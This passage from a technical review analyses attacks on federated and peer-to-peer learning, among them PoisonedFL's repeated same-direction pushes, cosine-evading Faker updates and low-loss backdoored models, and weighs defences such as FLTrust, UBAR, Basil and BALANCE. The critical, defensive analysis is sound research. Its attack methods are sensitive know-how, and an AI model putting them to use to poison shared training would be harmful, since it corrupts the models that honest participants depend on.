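The insider would normally need accomplices among the clients to plant the backdoor, because FLTrust leaves g0 out of the average and the backdoor can enter the model only through a client's update. An attacker who only wanted to degrade the model could do so with fewer accomplices, because bad root data can also reduce the weight given to the honest clients with the most useful knowledge.

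### Small pushes that add up

The remaining requirement is that harmful updates should not receive useful scores. The most damaging results since 2020 come from PoisonedFL, an attack Xie and colleagues introduced in 2024.

Earlier attacks work out the most damaging update afresh in every round. Xie and colleagues observed that these updates often cancel each other out. In a test on MNIST with the trimmed mean, one well-known attack reversed direction on more than 40 per cent of the parameters from one round to the next late in training. The model recovered and ended up accurate. PoisonedFL instead chooses a random direction at the start and pushes the model that way in every round, adjusting the size of the push so that a defence does not filter it out completely.

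A thousand equal pushes move the model a thousand times as far as one push if they share a direction, but only about √1000, or 32, times as far if their directions are unrelated. FLTrust scores each round separately and keeps no record of earlier ones, so it cannot detect a repeated push. The attacker needs only the global models, which the server sends to every client, and does not need to know the root dataset, the honest updates or even which defence the server uses.

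Xie and colleagues added 240 fake clients to 1,200 genuine ones, and a random tenth of all clients took part in each round. Under FLTrust, the error on MNIST rose from 3.43 to 88.65 per cent. Mouri and colleagues later ran the same attack against FLTrust and found it almost harmless. The table gives the rise in error that each group measured, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Xie and colleagues | Mouri and colleagues |
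|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 85.2 | 7.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 71.7 | 2.7 |
| Purchase-100 | 45.8 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 54.0 | 6.1 |

The share of fake clients, the data distribution, the participation rate and the number of clients do not explain this gap. On CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues found that the attack still broke FLTrust when only 5 per cent of clients were fake, and also when the data were IID. On Fashion-MNIST, the fraction of clients taking part in each round made almost no difference. Mouri and colleagues suggest that PoisonedFL is sensitive to its settings and does not suit small groups of clients, but in their own test on Purchase-100 with 10,000 clients, FLTrust lost only 3.6 points.

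The length of training is a more likely cause. Xie and colleagues studied the cancelling pushes in an MNIST run of well over 2,000 rounds, whereas Mouri and colleagues trained on MNIST for 275. An attack that works by accumulation should do less damage in a short run. The two groups may also have tested different versions of the defence. Mouri and colleagues say FLTrust's trust score depends partly on a client's past behaviour, but the original method doesn't use past behaviour. If their code does, it could detect a client that keeps pushing in the same direction. Until someone repeats both experiments with the same code and number of rounds, it would be unwise to rely on FLTrust in a long run that anyone can join.

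Xie and colleagues also tested defences against their own attack. One detector flagged clients whose updates kept the same signs from round to round, and another flagged clients whose updates were nearly identical to each other. Both caught the original attack but failed once the fake clients varied their updates enough, and the model's predictions were still close to random guessing. A third defence limited the total distance the model could move from its starting point. This lowered the error, but the error stayed high because the attacker still chose the direction of movement.

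Checking who the clients are may work better than any of these. Xie and colleagues accept that their attack is harder among a small number of verified institutions, such as banks and hospitals, because the attacker has to register many fake participants. Registering them is easier in an open network of volunteers, which lacks this barrier.

### Attackers that work alone

Identity checks do not help if malware has infected genuine devices. Mouri and colleagues designed the XFED attack for this situation. The infected clients cannot communicate with each other, and each one shifts its honest result backwards by an amount estimated from the global model's past movements. FLTrust lost at most 9 percentage points of accuracy to the stronger version of this attack. FLAME, a defence that filters out unusual updates without reference data, lost 79 points on MNIST. The reference data seem to have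 protected FLTrust, since comparing updates with g0 should reveal a backwards shift. Mouri and colleagues nevertheless object that a server with a root dataset violates a basic principle of federated learning, that the server should not store any client data. Employees can avoid this problem by producing the examples themselves, but this may be impossible for some tasks, such as diagnosis from medical records.

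Wang, Hu and Zou (2023), in *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?*, attack the cosine measure directly. A cosine reduces a comparison of many thousands of parameters to one number, so very different vectors can have the same score. Their attack, Faker, searches for a vector that scores as similar to an honest one even though many of its values are far off. Each attacker can do this alone, using its own honest result as a stand-in for the server's.

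In the main test on MNIST, each of 100 clients held five of the ten digits. FLTrust's error was 0.09 without an attack, 0.41 with five malicious clients and 0.90 with ten. Two older attacks left the error at 0.09 or lower. The new attack did less damage in other settings. With 20 malicious clients, the error was 0.34 when each client held two digits and 0.12 when the data were IID. When the malicious clients attacked in a single round, the error rose from 0.09 to 0.10.

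The highest figures may overstate FLTrust's vulnerability. On CIFAR-10 with ten malicious clients, the older attacks were almost as effective as Faker, with errors of 0.76 and 0.77 against 0.78. Cao and colleagues had found that FLTrust withstood attacks of this kind on CIFAR-10 with an error of at most 0.20, so the version that Wang and colleagues tested may have been weaker. Wang and colleagues' derivation also compares whole models, while FLTrust compares updates. A hostile model is much easier to disguise than a hostile update because all clients start the round from the same model. If that model is (10, 0), an honest client may return (10.1, 0) and a hostile one (9.9, 0). The models then have a cosine similarity of 1, although the updates have a cosine similarity of −1. If Wang and colleagues also compared whole models in their experiments, they tested an easier target than FLTrust.

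As a countermeasure, Wang and colleagues propose that the server wait for all submissions and then score them on a random selection of parameters. Scoring on about half of the parameters brought FLTrust's error on MNIST back to 0.10 with 10 or 20 malicious clients. It is unclear why this works so well. In a vector with many thousands of entries, a random half usually has nearly the same cosine as the whole, unless a few entries dominate. Wang and colleagues argue that the attacker cannot know which parameters will count, but a disguise that alters whole layers by a constant factor should look much the same in any random sample. Another group needs to replicate the result, preferably with attackers that expect the countermeasure.

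### Other sources of reference data

An organisation that cannot collect a root dataset might be able to draw one from existing data. Perifanis and Pavlidis took theirs from the provider's earlier training data, which takes almost no effort in the increasingly common case where clients fine-tune an existing model. Keeping 100 drawings per class also balances the dataset, provided that the clients work on the same classes as before. If they fine-tune the model for something new, the old data become a skewed reference. The provider also still has to trust that the earlier training data are clean.

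A server could also make a root dataset from synthetic data, using a technique from the PoisonedFL experiments. Xie and colleagues used the global models from the first 40 rounds to generate artificial examples that resembled the clients' data. Classifiers trained on these examples misclassified 9.94 per cent of real digits and 24.74 per cent of real clothing images. Xie and colleagues did not test the examples as a root dataset. They gave them to fake clients to help older attacks, which gained little from them on MNIST, where FLTrust's error was 3.7 per cent, compared with 3.4 per cent without an attack. A root dataset made this way would depend on the early rounds, which were free of attackers in their experiment. Someone who poisoned those rounds could influence the standard for all the later ones.

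If the server used a public dataset, it would not have to collect its own, but attackers could download the same examples and estimate g0. That alone might not defeat FLTrust, which did well in the 2020 tests against attackers that knew g0 exactly. A more serious concern is that the mix of examples in the public data may differ from the mix the clients hold, and the server cannot measure by how much.

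Clients could also donate examples, which would bring the mix closer to their own data, but malicious clients would donate too. If a fifth of the clients were malicious and every client gave the same number of examples, a fifth of the root dataset could be poisoned, twice the share in the calculation above. To remove the bad donations, the server would need to know which clients to trust, which is the problem the root dataset was supposed to solve.

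Without a server, the closest substitute is the data that each peer already has. A peer knows where its examples came from, and its neighbours cannot see them, so tampering and imitation are less of a concern. The main weakness is that the mix of classes can be skewed. In the milder non-IID setting of the 2024 peer-to-peer simulations by Fang and colleagues, about 80 per cent of each peer's examples came from one digit. At that degree of skew, the adaptive attack raised FLTrust's error on MNIST to 0.90. Each peer would also apply a different standard. Under the simplified cosine formula, two honest peers with different main digits would give each other a trust score of only 0.06.

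## Filtering neighbours by distance and by loss

A peer without clean reference data can still test a neighbour's model by measuring its distance from the peer's own model and by computing its loss on the peer's own training examples. Guo and colleagues combined the two tests in UBAR (uniform Byzantine-resilient aggregation rule). *Towards Byzantine-resilient Learning in Decentralized Systems* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented the method under an earlier name, MOZI, and some of the criticism discussed below uses that name.

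Each test is meant to make up for a weakness of the other. Distance alone is a poor guide because an attacker's model can be close to an honest one and still perform badly. Running every neighbour's model on data should take much longer than measuring distances, so UBAR measures distances first and runs only the nearest models. It measures distances from the peer's own model rather than from a mean or median of the received models, which attackers could shift.

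### The two filters

In each round, a peer takes six steps.

1. It sends its model x to its neighbours and receives theirs.
2. It draws a random batch of its own training examples and computes the loss and gradient of x on that batch.
3. It measures the straight-line distance from x to each neighbour's model and shortlists the nearest ones. The fraction it keeps is ρ, its estimate of the share of its neighbours that are honest.
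4. It computes the loss of each shortlisted model on the same batch, and keeps the models whose loss is no higher than that of x.
5. It averages the models that pass. If none passes, it takes the shortlisted model with the lowest loss. Call the result R.
6. It updates its own model: x ← αx + (1 − α)R − η · gradient.

As before, α is the weight the peer gives to its own model and η is the learning rate. Guo and colleagues set α to one half.

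Suppose that a peer with a loss of 1.0 has five neighbours and sets ρ to 0.4, which leaves two places on the shortlist.

| Neighbour | Distance | Loss | Type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | honest | passes both tests |
| B | 0.3 | 1.2 | hostile | fails the loss test |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | honest, with different data | discarded for distance |
| D | 4 | not tested | hostile | discarded for distance |
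| E | 9 | not tested | hostile | discarded for distance |

The peer shortlists A and B, and the loss test removes B. R is therefore A's model, and x moves halfway towards it before the gradient step. The loss test is needed because B's model is almost as close as A's. However, the peer never tests C, whose model would help it most. C learned from different data, which makes its model more useful but puts it further away.

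The peer had estimated ρ correctly, since two of its five neighbours are honest. An overestimate of 0.6 would have worked better, because A and C would have passed the loss test and B would still have failed.

Step 5 ensures that a peer always learns something from its neighbours, but it also lets attackers that fill the whole shortlist get a model accepted without passing the loss test. If A's loss had been 1.1, neither shortlisted model would have passed, and the peer would have used A's model anyway. To fill the shortlist in this example, two attackers would need to send models less than 0.2 away from x, which is easy for a neighbour that receives x and can wait before replying. The short distance limits the harm in any one round, but small pushes could add up, as PoisonedFL's did in one group's tests of FLTrust.

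### What "an arbitrary number" of attackers means

Guo and colleagues claim that every honest peer can train a correct model despite "an arbitrary number" of attackers. The claim depends on assumptions about ρ, the data and the network.

The shortlist holds a fraction ρ of the neighbours, so honest neighbours can fill it only if at most a fraction 1 − ρ of the neighbours are malicious. Each peer needs a value of ρ that suits its own neighbourhood. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022) explain in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* that the overall fraction of attackers is irrelevant in a network without a server. One attacker with links to everyone can have more influence than many attackers with few links, and it can send a different model along each link.

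Guo and colleagues suggest that peers assess the threat around them before training starts, but leave open how to do this accurately. A peer that has no information should set ρ to 1 divided by its number of neighbours, which assumes a single honest neighbour. This disables the loss test, because the shortlist then has one place and the peer uses the nearest model whether or not it passes. An attacker could take that place in every round by sending a near copy of x. Even an exact copy would do harm, because the peer would learn nothing from its honest neighbours.

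The method also requires IID data, so that a low loss on one peer's examples implies a low loss on everyone's. Finally, the honest subgraph (the network without the malicious peers and their links) must be connected so that knowledge can spread among all the honest peers.

The number of attackers is therefore arbitrary only in that the method sets no fixed limit. Each peer still has to know roughly what share of its neighbours is hostile.

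### The convergence theorem that disappeared

The 2020 version included a convergence theorem, and the survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022) credits MOZI with a proof of "strong convergence". The theorem is much weaker than that. It limits the distance between an honest peer's model and the best model, x*, after k rounds:

‖x − x*‖ ≤ (2T + ηT′) · (1 − α^(k−1)) / (1 − α) + C

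Here T is the largest distance between two honest peers' models, T′ is the largest difference between their gradients, and C is the distance from x* that honest peers would reach without attackers. The bound grows as training continues. With α at one half, it rises from C towards 4T + 2ηT′ + C. Guo and colleagues' definition of resilience requires honest models to converge to x*, which the bound does not show.

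The proof also assumes much of what it should establish. It takes for granted that honest models stay within a distance T of one another, although attackers might drive them apart. A lemma then limits the same distance to a little over 6T, which is weaker than the assumption. Another assumption is that hostile models always perform worse than honest ones on the common data distribution. (The printed formula has the inequality the wrong way round, and gives honest models the higher loss.)

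The 2022 journal version omits the convergence theorem. It keeps the result on how an attacker can shift the models of distant peers under plain averaging, and a bound on UBAR's computation per round, which is proportional to the number of neighbours times the number of parameters. Krum compares every pair of models, so its computation grows with the square of the number of neighbours. Neither result shows that UBAR works, so the evidence for it is experimental.

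### The original experiments

Guo and colleagues trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 30 honest peers. Any two peers were linked with probability 0.4, so an honest peer had about 12 honest neighbours on average. They then added enough attackers to make up 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the network. They kept ρ at 0.4 throughout and recorded the accuracy of the worst honest peer.

UBAR was compared with four other rules. DKrum and DMedian apply Krum and the median to the neighbours' models. DBulyan runs Krum repeatedly to select a group of models, then, for each parameter, averages the values closest to the median. BRIDGE, a rule designed for networks without a server, uses a trimmed mean.

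The attackers sent random numbers, reversed the sign of every parameter, or used what later work calls the Hidden attack, in which they collect the honest models and craft one that is hard to tell apart from them by distance but still disrupts training. UBAR produced a working model in all nine combinations of attack and attacker share. Under the Hidden attack, the other four rules failed when half of the network was hostile, and DMedian and BRIDGE failed even at 10 per cent.

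The failures at 50 per cent are unsurprising, because Krum and the median need an honest majority and DBulyan needs the attackers to be fewer than a quarter of the neighbours. The results at 10 per cent are better evidence for UBAR, because the other rules' requirements were met there.

UBAR also finished a round about 8 times faster than DKrum and 30 times faster than DBulyan, though DMedian and BRIDGE were slightly faster still.

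These experiments leave much of the original claim untested. Attackers never made up more than half of the network, and ρ was never higher than the overall share of honest peers. All the data were IID, and none of the attacks planted a backdoor. Fang and colleagues tested UBAR against a wider range of attacks in their 2024 simulations.

### Low loss on partial data

The loss test works only if hostile models have a higher loss than honest ones. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), who introduced LEARN in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, object that a true Byzantine attacker can craft a model whose loss is low only on the data of the honest peers that test it. They direct the objection at "MOZI" and cite the 2020 paper, so it applies to UBAR.

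Suppose a peer has examples of only three digits, 0, 1 and 2, and its model has a loss of 1.0 on them. A hostile neighbour sends a model with a loss of 0.5 on these three digits and 5 on the other seven. An honest neighbour sends a model with a loss of 1.2 on every digit. On its own examples, the peer measures losses of 0.5 and 1.2, so it accepts the hostile model and rejects the honest one. On a balanced set of digits, the hostile model would have a loss of 3.65, about three times that of the honest model.

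This attack depends on skewed data. With IID data, each peer's examples cover the whole task, so a model that does well on them will usually do well elsewhere. An accurate model with a backdoor can pass the loss test even with IID data, because the test cannot detect a fault that appears only on inputs the peer does not have, such as those containing the trigger. El-Mhamdi and colleagues did not test their objection in an experiment, and the distance filter would give an attacker less freedom than the loss test alone.

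The test may also reject honest neighbours even when the data are IID. Each peer runs the test on its own training examples, which its model has learned from and its neighbours' models have not. Once the models start to memorise their training data, a peer's model may have a lower loss on these examples than an equally good neighbour's model. UBAR would then use the exception in step 5 more often.

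Non-IID data make such rejections much more common, and He and colleagues conclude that the method works only for IID data. Guo and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and leave it to future work.

One response is to keep the distance filter and replace the loss test. Yang and Ghaderi (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-then-Clip Aggregation*, have each peer remove its most distant neighbours, up to a known limit on the total weight of the malicious ones. The peer then shortens the differences between its own model and the remaining models wherever they exceed a calculated radius. In the example with five neighbours, suppose the peer gives itself and each neighbour a weight of one sixth, and the limit is one third. The peer removes D and E. The radius comes to 0.44, so the peer keeps C but shortens its distance from 0.5 to 0.44. It also keeps B at full weight,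 because without a loss test it cannot detect a problem with a model so close to its own.

### Basil

*Basil* (Elkordy, Prakash and Avestimehr, 2021) keeps only the loss test. Its peers form a ring and train one at a time. They agree on an order by sharing their identity numbers and each shuffling the list with the same random seed.

When a peer's turn comes, it has the latest models from the S peers before it. It tests each one on a random batch of its own examples and picks the one with the lowest loss. It then trains this model for one step and sends the result to the next S peers. In a ring of six with S equal to 3, peer 1 chooses among the models of peers 4, 5 and 6 and sends the trained model to peers 2, 3 and 4. A peer doesn't use its own previous model or any measure of distance.

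If S is one more than the number of attackers, every peer always has at least one honest model to choose from. Smaller values usually suffice, because attackers can cut the ring only by occupying S consecutive places. With 33 attackers among 100 peers in random order, the chance of this is at most 0.05 per cent when S is 10 and about 9 per cent when S is 6. The calculation requires that attackers cannot create extra identities.

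Elkordy and colleagues also offer a proof that peers always select the most recent honest model, so that training proceeds as if the attackers were absent. However, the proof assumes that hostile models have a higher expected loss than honest ones, the same assumption that El-Mhamdi and colleagues criticised in UBAR.

The other problem is that the theorem requires a learning rate of at least 1/L, where L is the greatest curvature of the loss, and sets no upper limit. A large learning rate can make a model worse at every step. If the loss is a round bowl with a curvature of 1, a learning rate of 3 moves a model from a distance of 1 on one side of the minimum to a distance of 2 on the other, which quadruples the loss. The proof actually requires the learning rate to be below a limit that shrinks towards zero as the model nears the minimum. Late in training, the most recent honest model may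 therefore not be the best one. This fits the experiments, in which training slowed when peers had more models to choose from. Elkordy and colleagues suspect that noise sometimes made peers choose an older model and lose the training steps taken since.

The low-loss objection is more serious for Basil than for UBAR. If a hostile model passes the filter, a UBAR peer mixes it with its own model and perhaps with honest ones, while a Basil peer fully adopts the model with the lowest loss. An attacker could train a model for many extra steps to give it the lowest loss, while also planting a backdoor in it. The next honest peer would probably select that model, train it for one step and pass it on. Elkordy and colleagues tested only attacks that make the model less accurate.

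### How Basil compares with UBAR

In the main comparison, 67 honest peers and 33 attackers trained a small classifier on IID CIFAR-10 data. Basil peers chose among ten models, while UBAR peers formed links with probability 0.4. When the attackers sent random numbers, the worst honest peer was about 16 percentage points more accurate with Basil than with UBAR. Basil reached about 41 per cent accuracy, UBAR's best, after about 100 rounds, while UBAR needed about 500.

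Basil also kept its lead under the Hidden attack. Elkordy and colleagues started that attack only after 20 rounds, because it relies on the honest models being similar to one another. A rule based on loss should do well against it, because the attack was designed to defeat rules based on distance.

Much of the lead probably comes from the ring rather than the choice of defence. Even without attackers, Basil learned much faster than UBAR, and a ring whose peers simply accepted the previous model did better still. Both methods use the same amount of computation per round, with each peer taking one training step. On the ring, each step builds on the previous one, so a single model can accumulate the work of all the honest peers in one round. With UBAR, each peer takes one step from its own model and then mixes the result with its neighbours' models.

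It is also unclear whether Elkordy and colleagues ran UBAR with the right setting. They set ρ to 0.33 and call it the "Byzantine ratio", but in UBAR ρ is the share of honest neighbours, which was about 0.67. If they used 0.33 for the shortlist, UBAR tested only half as many neighbours as it should have. The running times suggest they used the right value. UBAR's loss tests took 0.012 seconds and Basil's took 0.019 seconds for ten models, which fits a shortlist of about two thirds.

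The same measurements cast doubt on the reason for having a distance filter. The filter took 0.027 seconds and saved about 0.007 seconds of loss tests, so testing every model would have been quicker for this small network. The filter's time may reflect inefficient code, because measuring a distance requires far fewer calculations than running a model on a batch of images.

Fewer rounds do not always take less time, because peers on a ring must wait for one another. Elkordy and colleagues report that Basil and UBAR took almost the same time to reach UBAR's best accuracy, but their figures imply that Basil was slower. At 10 megabits per second, sending one model takes about 0.38 seconds. A Basil round with 100 peers lasts about 40 seconds, and a UBAR round in which each peer receives ten models lasts about 4 seconds. By this calculation, Basil would need about 4,000 seconds for its 100 rounds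 and UBAR about 1,900 for its 500. A later variant, Basil+, shortens the wait by dividing the peers into groups that train at the same time.

### When each peer has seen only one class

Elkordy and colleagues then gave each peer images from only one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. UBAR failed completely, even without attackers. Basil reached a low accuracy without attackers and failed when attackers sent random numbers or reversed signs. A high loss was no longer good evidence of a bad neighbour, because a peer trained only on cats would measure a high loss for an honest model trained on lorries.

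The experiment may make UBAR look worse than it is. Elkordy and colleagues suggest that UBAR failed because each peer might end up with only its own model. Step 5 of the original rule should prevent this, since a peer uses the best shortlisted model when none passes the loss test. But their written version of the step chooses only among models that have already passed, so when none passes, there is no model to use. If their code does the same, the peers trained alone, whereas the original rule would have let them learn something about other classes.

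To remedy this, each peer passed 5 per cent of its images round the ring before training, shuffled with those of others to hide who had contributed them. With the shared images, Basil withstood both attacks and reached about 50 per cent accuracy after 500 rounds, while UBAR remained much less accurate.

Each of the 100 peers shared 25 of its 500 images, or 5 per cent, so every peer received 2,475 images from the others, almost five times as many as it had started with. The shared images covered all ten classes and removed most of the skew. They also served as a common reference set, much like FLTrust's root dataset, except that the attackers could contribute to it. The attackers in these experiments corrupted only the models they sent, so it is unclear whether the remedy would still work if they shared poisoned images.

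## Using a peer's own model as the standard

Basil's shared images are a reliable reference only if the peers that contribute them are honest, and UBAR requires each peer to know what share of its neighbours is honest. Other rules aim to avoid both requirements by having each peer compare its neighbours' models with the one it trained itself. The peer limits how far a neighbour's model may be from its own or how much influence it may have, but the right limit is hard to choose.

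### FLTrust without its server

Fang and colleagues adapted FLTrust for peers to compare it with their own method, BALANCE. Each peer trains its model and exchanges it with its neighbours. It then computes the cosine between its own model and each neighbour's, and drops every neighbour whose cosine is not positive. It rescales the remaining models to the length of its own and averages them with equal weights. Finally, it mixes this average with its own model in equal parts.

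This differs from the original in four ways:

- The peer compares whole models, while FLTrust's server compares updates.
- The cosine decides only whether a model counts. A cosine of 0.01 earns the same weight as one of 0.99.
- The standard comes from one peer's data, which may consist mostly of a single digit, and not from a root dataset that represents the whole task.
- The peer's own model makes up half of the result, whereas FLTrust's server leaves its own update out of the average.

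The first two changes remove most of the protection. Whole models that share a starting point have a cosine close to 1 even when their updates are opposed, so the test catches only models that point in an entirely different direction from the peer's own. If the peer's model has a length of 10, a neighbour can send a model at almost a right angle to it, which lies about 14 away after rescaling. Even with nine honest neighbours to dilute its effect, the neighbour's model moves the peer's by about 0.7 in one round.

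This version more likely fails because it accepts too many models than because it rejects useful ones. Fang and colleagues suggest that a peer with unusual data mistakes honest neighbours for malicious ones, but their results hardly support this. With no attackers, this version matched plain averaging even when each peer held only three of the ten digits, so it probably rejected few useful models.

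### Self-centred clipping

He and colleagues keep every neighbour but limit how far each can pull. They first called their rule self-centred clipping and later renamed it ClippedGossip:

x_i ← Σ W_ij · (x_i + clip(x_j − x_i, τ))

clip(z, τ) = min(1, τ/‖z‖) · z

Here x_i is the peer's own model, x_j is a neighbour's, and W_ij is the weight that peer i gives to neighbour j. The weights, including the peer's own, add up to 1. If a neighbour's model lies within radius τ of the peer's own, it enters the average unchanged. If it is further away, the peer shortens the difference between the two models to τ and keeps its direction. A neighbour with a weight of one sixth can therefore move the peer's model by at most τ/6 in a round, however extreme the model it sends.

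The weights must also resist manipulation. One option is to set W_ij to 1/(d + 1), where d is the number of links held by whichever of the two peers has more. A malicious neighbour can lie about its own number of links, but it cannot raise its weight above 1/(d_i + 1), where d_i is the honest peer's number of links. Each peer also trains with momentum, following a running average of its recent gradients. This reduces the variation among honest models, which makes it harder for attackers to disguise malicious models as honest ones.

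The theoretical radius balances two kinds of harm. If the malicious neighbours have a total weight of δ, they can move the model by at most δτ. Clipping also discards some of the honest neighbours' influence. For an honest neighbour at distance d, the loss is at most d²/τ, multiplied by its weight. A larger radius increases the first harm and reduces the second. The two limits are equal when

τ² = (1/δ) · Σ W_ij · ‖x_i − x_j‖²

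where the sum covers only the honest neighbours.

Suppose a peer has five neighbours and gives one sixth of the weight to each of their models and to its own. Four honest models lie at distances 1, 1, 2 and 2 from the peer's model, and a malicious one lies at 60. The theoretical clipping radius is √10, or about 3.2, so the peer clips only the malicious model, which can then move the peer's model by at most 0.53.

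But the peer cannot calculate this radius, because it does not know which neighbours to include in the sum. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) objects that the formula breaks the basic assumption that nobody knows who is honest. For practical use, He and colleagues give a different formula. The peer assumes an upper limit on the malicious weight, takes the nearest models until they make up the rest of the weight, and sets τ² to the weighted sum of their squared distances. In the example, a limit of one sixth gives a radius of 1.3, which reduces the influence of the two honest neighbours at distance 2 by about a third. This radius is less than half the theoretical one, because the practical formula has no factor of 1/δ, although He and colleagues describe the practical radius as slightly smaller.

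The peer must count its own weight when it selects the nearest models. Otherwise all five neighbours would fit within the allowed five sixths, and the attacker's distance of 60 would raise the radius to about 25.

The practical formula therefore again requires a known limit on the attackers. A fixed radius does not, but someone has to choose it. He and colleagues used a radius of 1 in most of their tests on handwritten digits. In a network of ten honest and two malicious peers, they found similar accuracy with fixed radii from 0.1 to 10. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, however, calls the threshold "a very sensitive parameter". The comparison by He and colleagues is weak evidence that the choice rarely matters, because it covered only three standard attacks and left out their own dissensus attack, which tries to stop honest peers from agreeing.

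He and colleagues also prove a convergence result that allows non-IID data and non-convex losses. With a suitable radius and few enough attackers for the network's connectivity, the average squared gradient falls to the order of

δ_max · ζ² / s²

Here δ_max is the largest malicious weight around any honest peer, ζ measures how much honest peers' gradients differ, and s is the connectivity of the honest subgraph. The connectivity is 1 when every honest peer has a link to every other and approaches 0 as the network comes close to splitting. The remaining error disappears if the data are IID or there are no attackers.

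Fang and colleagues describe the rule differently, saying that a peer shortens any received model that is longer than its own to the same length as its own. This limits the received model's length but not its distance from the peer's model. If the peer's model has a length of 10, a received model of the same length that points the opposite way is 20 away and passes unchanged. If their code follows this description, their experiments tested a much weaker defence than the one He and colleagues proposed.

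### BALANCE

BALANCE, the method that Fang and colleagues proposed in 2024, either accepts or rejects each neighbour. Peer i accepts the model of neighbour j if

‖w_i − w_j‖ ≤ γ · exp(−κt/T) · ‖w_i‖

where w_i and w_j are the two models after local training, t is the current round, and T is the planned number of rounds. The constant γ sets the starting limit as a fraction of the length of the peer's own model, and κ sets how fast the limit shrinks. The peer averages the accepted models equally and mixes the result with its own model, again with half of the weight on each.

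Fang and colleagues used γ = 0.3 and κ = 1 in most of their experiments. With these values, the limit on distance falls from 3.0 to about 1.1 for a peer whose model stays at length 10. This limit also restricts the length and direction of an accepted model.

| Stage of training | Greatest distance | Length of an accepted model | Greatest angle to the peer's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 7.0 to 13.0 | 17° |
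| Halfway | 1.8 | 8.2 to 11.8 | 10° |
| End | 1.1 | 8.9 to 11.1 | 6° |

The peer version of FLTrust allows an angle of almost 90 degrees.

The limit shrinks because honest models should move closer together as training settles. A large κ shrinks it too fast, so peers reject honest models, while a large γ makes them accept malicious ones. The schedule also requires a planned end to training, so an open-ended run would need a different schedule.

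Shrinking the limit during training has only a modest effect. When Fang and colleagues kept the limit at its starting value, the worst error on MNIST under their adaptive attack rose from 0.11 to 0.14. One reason may be that late attacks do less damage. In a separate test with the median rule, the Trim attack produced an error of 0.55 when it ran only in the first half of training and 0.38 when it ran only in the second.

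In a variant of BALANCE, a peer rejects any neighbour whose model is further from its own than the median neighbour's. The variant's error reached 0.18 under the Trim attack. It rejects about half of the neighbours even when all of them are honest, while BALANCE can accept them all.

A peer using BALANCE can also reject all its neighbours' models, in which case the formula as written divides by zero. The peer can keep its own model for that round, but if this happens repeatedly, it is training alone.

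That could easily happen if peers start from different models. Two random models with many parameters are nearly at right angles, so if both have a length of 10, they are about 14 apart, well over the limit of 3.0. But Fang and colleagues report that when peers started from different models, BALANCE kept the worst error at or below 0.11 under every attack, compared with 0.29 for peers that trained alone. Their starting models were probably variations on a common one. Without a server to supply a common starting model, the peers have to agree on one before BALANCE can help.

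### What the theorems for BALANCE establish

Fang and colleagues prove two convergence theorems. The first covers strongly convex losses. After T rounds, the expected excess loss of an honest peer's model satisfies

F(w_T) − F(w*) ≤ (1 − μη)^T · [F(w_0) − F(w*)] + 2Lησ²/μ + 2γGR(1 − α)/(μη)

Here F is the loss over all the data, w* is the best model, and μ and L are the least and greatest curvature of the loss. The learning rate is η, σ² measures the noise in a peer's gradients, and α is the weight on its own model. G is an upper limit on the length of the gradient, and R is an upper limit on the length of the model.

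The second theorem covers non-convex losses such as those of neural networks. It limits the average squared length of the gradient over the T rounds:

average of ‖∇F‖² ≤ 2[F(w_0) − F(w*)]/(ηT) + 4Lησ² + 4γGR(1 − α)/η

In both theorems, the first term vanishes as training continues. The second reflects noise, and a smaller learning rate reduces it. The third comes from the models the peer accepts. It is proportional to γ, does not shrink with more rounds, and grows when the learning rate falls. Fang and colleagues point out that attacks do not slow the convergence rate, which is true of the first term, but the peers converge only to within a distance bounded by the other two terms.

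With the default settings, that distance is too large to be informative. The theorems require a learning rate of at most 1/(4L), so with γ = 0.3 and α = 0.5, the third term of the second theorem is at least 2.4LGR. But the assumptions already limit the squared gradient to 2LGR if w*, where the gradient is zero, has length at most R. The gradient cannot exceed G, and it cannot exceed 2LR because two models of length at most R are at most 2R apart. The bound would therefore hold even if the peers learned nothing. The same calculation applies to the first theorem.

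Part of the problem is that the proof uses the starting limit for every round, even though the limit shrinks. Accounting for this would reduce the term in the second theorem by about a third, bringing it below 2LGR at the largest permitted learning rate but not at much smaller ones.

The theorems also cannot show any benefit from cooperation. The proof treats the pull of every accepted neighbour as an error, even when that neighbour is honest, so the bound is tightest when γ is zero and the peer ignores everyone. This fits the assumption that the data are IID, under which a peer's gradient points on average in the right direction for everyone's data and a peer can learn the whole task alone. Fang and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and note that their experiments do not depend on it. Most of those experiments use non-IID data, so the case for BALANCE depends on the experiments rather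 than the theorems.

### Clustering with the peer's own model as anchor

*Byzantine-robust Decentralized Federated Learning via Dual-domain Clustering and Trust Bootstrapping*, a 2024 conference paper by Sun, Liu and colleagues, replaces the fixed limit with a comparison between groups. Its method, DFL-Dual, is meant for peers whose neighbours are mostly malicious. In each round, a peer takes four steps.

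1. It measures the straight-line distance between every pair of models, including its own.
2. It builds a small artificial dataset for each model by searching for inputs that would have produced that model's latest change. It measures how far apart these datasets are with the Wasserstein distance, the least movement that turns one set of values into the other, and combines the two distances into one.
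3. For each model, it divides the others into a near group and a far group. It selects the group with the higher average cosine to its own model and adds up the distances from the model in question to that group. Dividing this sum by the same sum for its own model gives a divergence rate.
4. It divides all the models into two groups by divergence rate, keeps the group with the higher average cosine to its own model, and averages that group.

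Each peer therefore uses its own model to make both selections. It could instead choose the more tightly packed group, but malicious neighbours can form a tight group by sending similar models. When Sun and colleagues tested this alternative under the scaling attack on MNIST, the backdoor's success rate rose from 0.5 to 95 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the same change altered the success rate by less than one percentage point under all three attacks, so the distances alone were enough there.

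The cosine compares whole models, as in the peer version of FLTrust. Comparing two groups uses the cosine better than a threshold of zero does, because a difference as small as 0.99 against 0.98 can decide which group the peer keeps. However, the method always forms two groups, so a peer discards some neighbours even when all of them are honest. In a test with ten honest peers and non-IID data, discarding them did no visible harm.

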